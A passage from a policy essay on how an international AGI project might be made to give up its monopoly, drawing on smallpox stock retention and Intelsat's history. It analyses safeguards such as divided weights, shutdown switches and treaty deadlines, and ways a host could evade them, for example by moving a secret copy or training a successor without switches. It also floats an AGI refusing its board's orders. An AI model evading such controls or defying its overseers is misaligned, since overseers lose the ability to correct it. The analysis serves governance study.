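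Keeping the virus may well have been the right decision. If the chance of an escape is only one in 100,000 each year, even a modest improvement in treatment could justify a long wait. But the way governments reached the decision is troubling. In 1999 they agreed to delay destruction by about three years, and nobody at the time had to defend a delay of 30. By the next planned review, the virus will have been kept for more than 35 years past its first destruction date.

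An AGI's holder would find it even easier to keep putting off dissolution than the holders of the smallpox virus have found it to put off destroying their stocks. The virus is useful for only a few kinds of research, whereas the AGI's holder could always promise another cure or a cheaper source of energy. The holder could also use the AGI to stop an assembly from voting, which nobody can do with a stored virus.

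### Telling a reason from a pretext

A holder with a real reason to wait should be able to state in advance what would make a handover acceptable. For example, the holder might require that laboratories on three continents can produce a vaccine within 60 days of finding a new pathogen. "When the world is ready" doesn't count, because nobody could show that this condition had been met. Meeting the conditions must also trigger the handover. WHO's advisers said fairly precisely that they wanted a second drug, but they hadn't promised to recommend destruction once they had it.

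If dangers appear that nobody foresaw when the holder wrote its list, the holder should be free to add a condition, provided it explains what has changed and how much longer it expects to need. If it adds a new condition every time it meets an old one, it probably never intended to finish.

The holder should also name evidence that would prove it wrong. In the invented example, waiting makes sense at 12% only because the risk is forecast to fall to 8%. If the risk is still 12% two years later, the holder should hand over or explain why its next forecast deserves more trust. A holder using the argument as a pretext would treat any result as a reason for delay, claiming that waiting is working if defences improve and that a handover is still too dangerous if they don't. The holder should also consider evidence about the monopoly. For example, if an audit found a secret loyalty in the AGI, the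 holder should hand over sooner, once engineers had removed the loyalty.

Because the holder has so much to gain from waiting, someone else should judge whether it has met its conditions. A suitable judge would suffer from a seizure of power but wouldn't benefit from getting the technology. Hardly anyone fits that description perfectly, so a panel whose members have opposing interests might be the best available. A hospital association, a rival government and a group of the project's own engineers would at least be biased in different directions. The panel would need access to the AGI and the holder's unpublished test results, as well as authority to rule on the handover. WHO's inspectors have no such authority over the smallpox virus.

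The last sign of sincerity is visible work towards meeting the conditions. The handover risk falls only if people build defences and train the institutions that will take over, and the holder's AGI can supply the world's best researchers for this, in as many copies as the holder can afford to run. If the holder cites engineered pathogens as the reason for delay, outsiders can ask how much of its computing power it uses to develop vaccines and air filters. A figure of 1% would be hard to justify if most of the rest went into weapons and a more powerful AGI. The smallpox laboratories do fairly well by this measure, since their work during the delay has produced drugs and diagnostic tests.

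A clever holder could satisfy all of this for a while, perhaps by choosing a condition that it could quietly prevent anyone from meeting, and an honest holder could fail through bad planning. An insincere reason can also be true. A dictator who warns that breaking up the project would arm terrorists may be right, even if the warning is convenient.

Catching the holder making excuses therefore doesn't show that a handover is safe. In the example, if this happened after one year, the handover would still carry a 12% risk, and waiting another year would reduce it to 8%. But a holder who invents reasons to keep power is more likely to abuse it, so 3% a year is no longer a believable estimate of that danger. If the true figure is 5%, the holder should hand over now, because waiting another year would add more risk than it removes.

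## Time limits and safeguards that could force a handover

A holder might refuse a handover it ought to make, and by then nobody may be able to force one. The founders of an AGI project would want a promise about its ending before contributing chips, money and engineers. But the promise would fall due after the project succeeded, when the holder might no longer need anything from them. Political scientists call this a commitment problem.

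Suppose keeping control is worth 100 to the holder and handing it over is worth 40, so breaking the promise gains it 60. If the other members could inflict a loss of 80 by withholding parts for chip factories, the holder would keep its promise. Once its AGI could design replacements for those parts, withholding them might inflict a loss of only 10, and the holder would gain more by breaking its promise. This could happen even if the holder was sincere when it signed. Members who foresee this should give the promise little weight, and some might refuse to join or might start their own project.

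The members could schedule the handover earlier, while they can still threaten the holder with a loss of 80. They could also make handing over more attractive by guaranteeing the holder a large share of future profits. If that made handing over worth 95 to the holder, breaking the promise would gain it only 5, and a threatened loss of 10 would be enough to deter it. But a holder with a decisive advantage would face no real threat, so it would keep the promise only if it wanted to. Forethought's history of Intelsat, the satellite organisation, leaves open whether anyone could enforce a commitment against a member in that position.

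### What happens if nobody agrees

A treaty can limit a project's life in several ways. They differ most when the date arrives and the members can't agree.

| Rule | What happens on the date | If nobody agrees | Who can gain by stalling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review clause | Members meet to discuss changes | The old rules continue | Whoever likes the old rules |
| Renewable term | Members vote on another term | The agreement ends | Whoever would do better without it |
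| Automatic expiry | The agreement ends, and members need a new treaty to continue | The agreement ends | Whoever would do better without it |

A review clause is the weakest of these against a reluctant holder, which can attend every meeting and reject every proposal.

How well a renewable term limits a project depends on the vote needed to renew it. MacAskill's draft treaty would give the United States 52% of the votes, so if renewal required only a simple majority, the United States could renew the arrangement alone indefinitely. Members can also vote to remove the time limit, as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's members did in 1995. Automatic expiry is harder to avoid, because continuing would require a new treaty, which would bind only the governments that signed it.

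The project could continue after the agreement ended. If the AGI treaty lapsed, the smaller members would lose their votes, while the United States would still have the data centres on its territory. Every country would also be free to train its own AGI. Expiry could therefore hurt the countries it was supposed to protect, unless the treaty also settled who would get the weights, machines and staff.

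The members could agree in advance that the project would publish its weights if talks failed. That would frighten everyone into negotiating, but it would give an advantage to whichever government was least afraid of publication. A gentler rule might work better, such as one that took five percentage points of the votes from the largest member for every year without a new agreement. A country that began with 52% would lose its majority after one year. After four years it would have 32%, too little to block a decision that needed two-thirds. Stalling would weaken that country's position each year, without a single deadline that could set off a crisis. The rule would still depend on that country obeying the votes.

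### The draft treaty's deadline

Forethought's draft treaty is written as an interim arrangement. Its members must make "definitive arrangements" within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever is sooner. If the project developed AGI in 2030, the deadline would be 2035. If it developed AGI after 2040 or not at all, the deadline would be 2045.

MacAskill and Hadshar have a good reason for leaving the permanent rules until later. They argue in a Forethought paper that designing a world government is very hard and that people will do it better after more thought and with AGI's help. But during those five years, members may become less able to insist on good rules even as the advice they get improves. If AGI led to superintelligence within a year, the deadline would arrive at least four years after the holder had become too strong to compel. Starting the talks sooner would help, perhaps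 when AI could do most AI research but the project still depended on foreign chip suppliers.

The draft also doesn't make clear who would decide that the five years had begun. It allows an expert committee to rule on when the project has reached AGI, but it doesn't specify who would appoint the experts. Appointing them isn't on the list of major decisions, so the United States might be able to choose them by itself. Because the definition of AGI includes a cost condition, a holder could also argue that the project hasn't reached AGI while its robots still cost more than human plumbers. The 2045 date at least limits how long it could make this argument.

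The draft leaves out several other things that matter more:

- **The vote.** It doesn't specify what majority could adopt the definitive arrangements. If they counted as an amendment to the treaty, they would need two-thirds, and the United States could block them.
- **The content.** New rules that left the same government in charge permanently would meet the deadline.
- **The default.** It doesn't specify what would happen if the talks failed. The interim rules might continue, which would reward the United States for stalling, or the whole treaty might lapse.

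Intelsat's founding agreement was clearer. The *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (UK Treaty Series, 1966) required the permanent arrangements to be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies. They also had to protect the original investments and give every party an opportunity to help decide general policy. The interim rules would stay in force until the permanent ones replaced them.

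The agreement also set dates for the steps along the way:

| Step | Date in the 1964 agreement | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The governing committee reports on the options | By 1 January 1969 | It reported in December 1968 |
| The United States convenes a conference | Within three months of the report | The conference opened in February 1969 |
| The permanent arrangements take effect | Aim of 1 January 1970 | They took effect in February 1973 |

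Governments met the deadlines for writing a report and holding a conference, but they completed the step that required them all to agree three years late. The delay did little harm, because the satellites kept working and no member was about to become unstoppable. An AGI treaty could sensibly copy the minimum terms and the deadlines for each step. Copying the default, which kept the interim rules in force during the delay, would be riskier, because three more years might give the AGI's holder enough time to become unstoppable.

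### Divided weights, scattered data centres and shutdown switches

Besides the deadline, MacAskill's proposal includes physical safeguards to stop the United States from taking full control once the project has AGI.

The founders would encrypt the model's weights and divide them so that unlocking them required the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Cryptographers call this method secret sharing. Suppose the key is a number, and any two of three countries should be able to recover it. An engineer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each country one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, but a single point reveals nothing, because lines through it can cross the axis anywhere. For six of nine countries, the engineer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

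This would work well for a copy in storage, but chips have to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an AGI that did much of the world's work would be running all the time. A government that seized the data centre could try to copy the weights from the machines. Chips that kept the weights encrypted until the last moment would make this harder, though a government with unlimited access to the hardware and help from its designers might still succeed. The scheme is also politically difficult, because six of the other eight founders could unlock the weights without the United States.

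Dividing the weights wouldn't prevent anyone from building a successor. If the American government ordered a running AGI to design and train a better model, the new weights would be in one piece unless the project's software automatically divided them too. Whoever controlled the training could switch that software off.

Spreading the data centres across several countries is probably a better defence against a sudden seizure. Soldiers who seized a data centre in Virginia wouldn't control the one in Japan, and if half the project's compute were outside the United States, the other founders would still have as much as the Americans. But those founders would have to act together and keep enough engineers to run the AGI without American help.

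How long this balance lasted would depend on how much compute it took to train a successor. If training one required 70% of the project's compute, neither side could do it alone. But at the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, the requirement would fall below 50% in less than four months, or sooner if AGIs were working on better methods. The first side to train a much better model might then be able to disable the other's machines.

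The third safeguard is a set of shutdown switches that the leaders of every founding country could use. The proposal doesn't specify whether one leader could use a switch alone. If one could, and each founder had a 1% chance per year of shutting the AGI down by mistake or to blackmail the others, the chance of at least one such shutdown would be about 8.6% per year. Hospitals and power grids might depend on the AGI by then. Requiring three founders to agree would prevent most of these shutdowns, but it would also give a government that was seizing the data centres more time to disconnect the switches.

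Disconnection would be harder if the chips worked only with a licence that the other founders had to keep renewing, because cutting the cable would then turn the machines off. MacAskill also mentions a milder version that the United States might find easier to accept, in which each founder owns a fraction of the chips and can destroy only its own. A government that seized everything would lose the others' chips.

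Neither version would stop a successor that ran somewhere else. The host government could secretly move a copy to an ordinary commercial data centre, or have the AGI design chips without switches. The founders might not know there was anything to shut down. If the government changed only the AGI's instructions, the founders might see nothing unusual.

These safeguards might last only months against a determined host. The other founders could still use those months to withhold chipmaking equipment, recall their engineers and tell the public what had happened, if they had agreed beforehand to do so. These measures would hurt the host more before it had a successor than after.

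### Could the project ignore its checks?

Forethought's paper on a single Western project warns that a very powerful project could ignore its checks and balances. The same objection applies to locks and switches. Someone has to carry out every check, so the objection is much stronger once AGI has replaced the project's engineers and suppliers.

One response is to build the deadline into the AGI itself. The draft treaty would let members limit the principles the AGI follows, for example to prevent it from being loyal to any single country or person. Members could add a rule that the AGI must stop taking orders from the interim board if the deadline passes without a new agreement. If the board then tried to stay in power, its AGI workforce would refuse to help, as human soldiers and officials sometimes have.

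The holder could try to retrain the AGI without the rule. That would be harder if the AGI did most of the project's engineering and refused to help, but some human engineers would probably still know how to do it. The AGI would also have to judge whether a new agreement was genuine. If it mistook a legitimate one for a fraud, it might disobey a lawful government. Stopping everything except essential services would be safer than choosing new rulers, because people could recover more easily if the AGI had judged wrongly.

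For this to work, the rule would have to survive years of use and be passed on to every successor, and the other founders would need a way to check that nobody had secretly removed it. Nobody has shown how to do this for an AGI. But it is the one safeguard that might become stronger, rather than weaker, as AI replaced human staff.

### How Intelsat's monopoly ended

The United States, Intelsat's leading member, gave up control of the organization on roughly the terms it had promised. According to Forethought's history, it began in 1964 with 60.1% of the votes, and the rules for admitting new members guaranteed it at least 50.5%. The most important decisions also needed another 12.5% from other members. Under the permanent arrangements of 1973, the American share could not exceed 40%. COMSAT, the American company that managed the satellites, had to give up that role by 1979.

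The United States had agreed to renegotiate because it wanted a quick deal that favoured it in the short term. Both the Americans and the Europeans expected the US technological lead to shrink, so the Europeans expected better terms later. American negotiators tried to make the interim period as long as possible. Still, the United States was only promising to give up influence it expected to lose anyway.

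Breaking the promise would also have put the global network at risk, because it needed ground stations in other countries, whose governments had to build them or let someone else do so. The United States depends on its allies even more for AGI, at least until it has enough chips. Forethought notes that if the United States expected its dominance to grow over time, it might be less willing to trade later influence for early control.

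*Communication Breakdown?* (Katkin, 2005) describes how competition and American law ended Intelsat's monopoly. The 1973 agreement was permanent, so it set no time limit on the monopoly. Members weren't supposed to set up separate international systems that would cause Intelsat "significant economic harm", but Intelsat probably had no way to enforce this, and it approved several regional systems itself.

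In November 1984 President Reagan decided that satellites competing with Intelsat were in the national interest. Intelsat's other 108 members supported a resolution against any separate system linking the United States and Europe, but the American regulator licensed one. The first private American satellite for international service was launched in 1988, the year AT&T finished the first fibre-optic cable across an ocean. By 2000 there were more than 200 commercial communications satellites in geostationary orbit, and Intelsat owned 19 of them.

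Intelsat's managers came to want privatisation too. Intelsat's rules required it to serve remote places and charge every country the same price for the same service, and it had to consult more than 140 governments and their telecommunications companies. In 1999 its members decided to turn it into an ordinary company.

The US Congress didn't trust them to finish the job. In March 2000 it passed the ORBIT Act, which stopped Intelsat from expanding its American services until it met a list of conditions. If it missed the deadlines, it would lose the right to sell all but a few basic services in the United States. If it complied, it could enter the American domestic market for the first time. On 18 July 2001 Intelsat transferred its satellites to a private company.

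The new company also had to reduce the stake held by its former owners, many of them government agencies. Congress moved the deadline for selling shares to the public from 2002 to 2004 and then to 2005, and finally allowed a private sale instead. Investors bought the company for $5 billion in January 2005. The deadline slipped by more than two years but still had an effect, because Congress could carry out its threat and Intelsat's successor needed American customers.

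In 2001, though, the United States, the most powerful member, demanded an end to the monopoly because American companies hoped to profit from the change. The privatisation is therefore poor evidence that weaker countries could force a reluctant holder to give up control. The 1973 handover is better evidence that they could, but only if the holder expects its lead to shrink.

### The supervisor that remained

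The members worried that a private company would neglect poor countries with no other link to the world, so they kept a small treaty body, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization (ITSO), to supervise the company. ITSO has no satellites and relies on a Public Services Agreement, which the treaty text in Irish Treaty Series (2009) describes as legally binding. The company has to maintain global coverage, serve countries that depend on it and give everyone access without discrimination. Katkin reports that 69 countries qualified for protection because they were poor or had few telephone lines. The company couldn't raise the prices it charged them above the old level until 2013.

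Katkin also discussed what would happen in 2013, when ITSO was due to run out of money, but ITSO is still operating. It had 149 member countries in May 2026 and now supervises SES, the company that bought Intelsat in July 2025, according to ITSO (2026). Since 2017 its treaty has also included a real penalty. If the company misuses certain orbital radio frequencies it took over from the old organisation, they may be given to another company that accepts the same public duties.

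But ITSO's members don't have to pay anything, so it needs money from SES, the company it supervises. ITSO's *DG Contribution on WG Recommendations* (2026) includes a recommendation that ITSO reach agreements with SES on several years of funding and on debts from the time of Intelsat's bankruptcy. The two would also have to agree on how to cover the costs of any future legal dispute under the Public Services Agreement. ITSO is unlikely to be very aggressive toward SES if it has to ask SES for the money to bring a case against it.

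An AGI project that kept only an inspectorate could avoid this weakness by funding the inspectorate through an endowment or a fixed tax on compute before closing the rest. The penalty over frequencies is also worth copying, because an inspectorate that could transfer a developer's chip licences to a competitor would have some power without an AGI or an army.

### Why competition was safe for satellites

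A rival satellite could take Intelsat's customers, but it couldn't help a terrorist make a pathogen or let its owner disarm every other country. If a company cut corners and its satellite failed, the company and its customers bore most of the loss. Satellites had military uses, but armed forces ran their own systems. A one-year lead also didn't allow an operator to design satellites so much better that nobody else could ever catch up.

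The main danger was that competitors would serve only the profitable routes and leave poor countries with worse service or higher prices. ITSO, a small office with a contract, could deal with that. If it failed, an island might pay more for telephone calls, but its government would have time to complain. Governments could have less time to respond to the failure of an AGI inspectorate, which might not be noticed until an epidemic had begun.

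An AGI project therefore can't safely end its monopoly the way Intelsat's ended, by letting competitors multiply until the monopoly no longer mattered. Those competitors might start the race that the project was created to prevent. Pressure would have to come from somewhere else, such as governments that controlled the supply of chips or refused to buy from a project that had missed its deadline. Congress could threaten Intelsat because a satellite company needs customers, but an AGI project that could make almost everything for itself would need customers much less.
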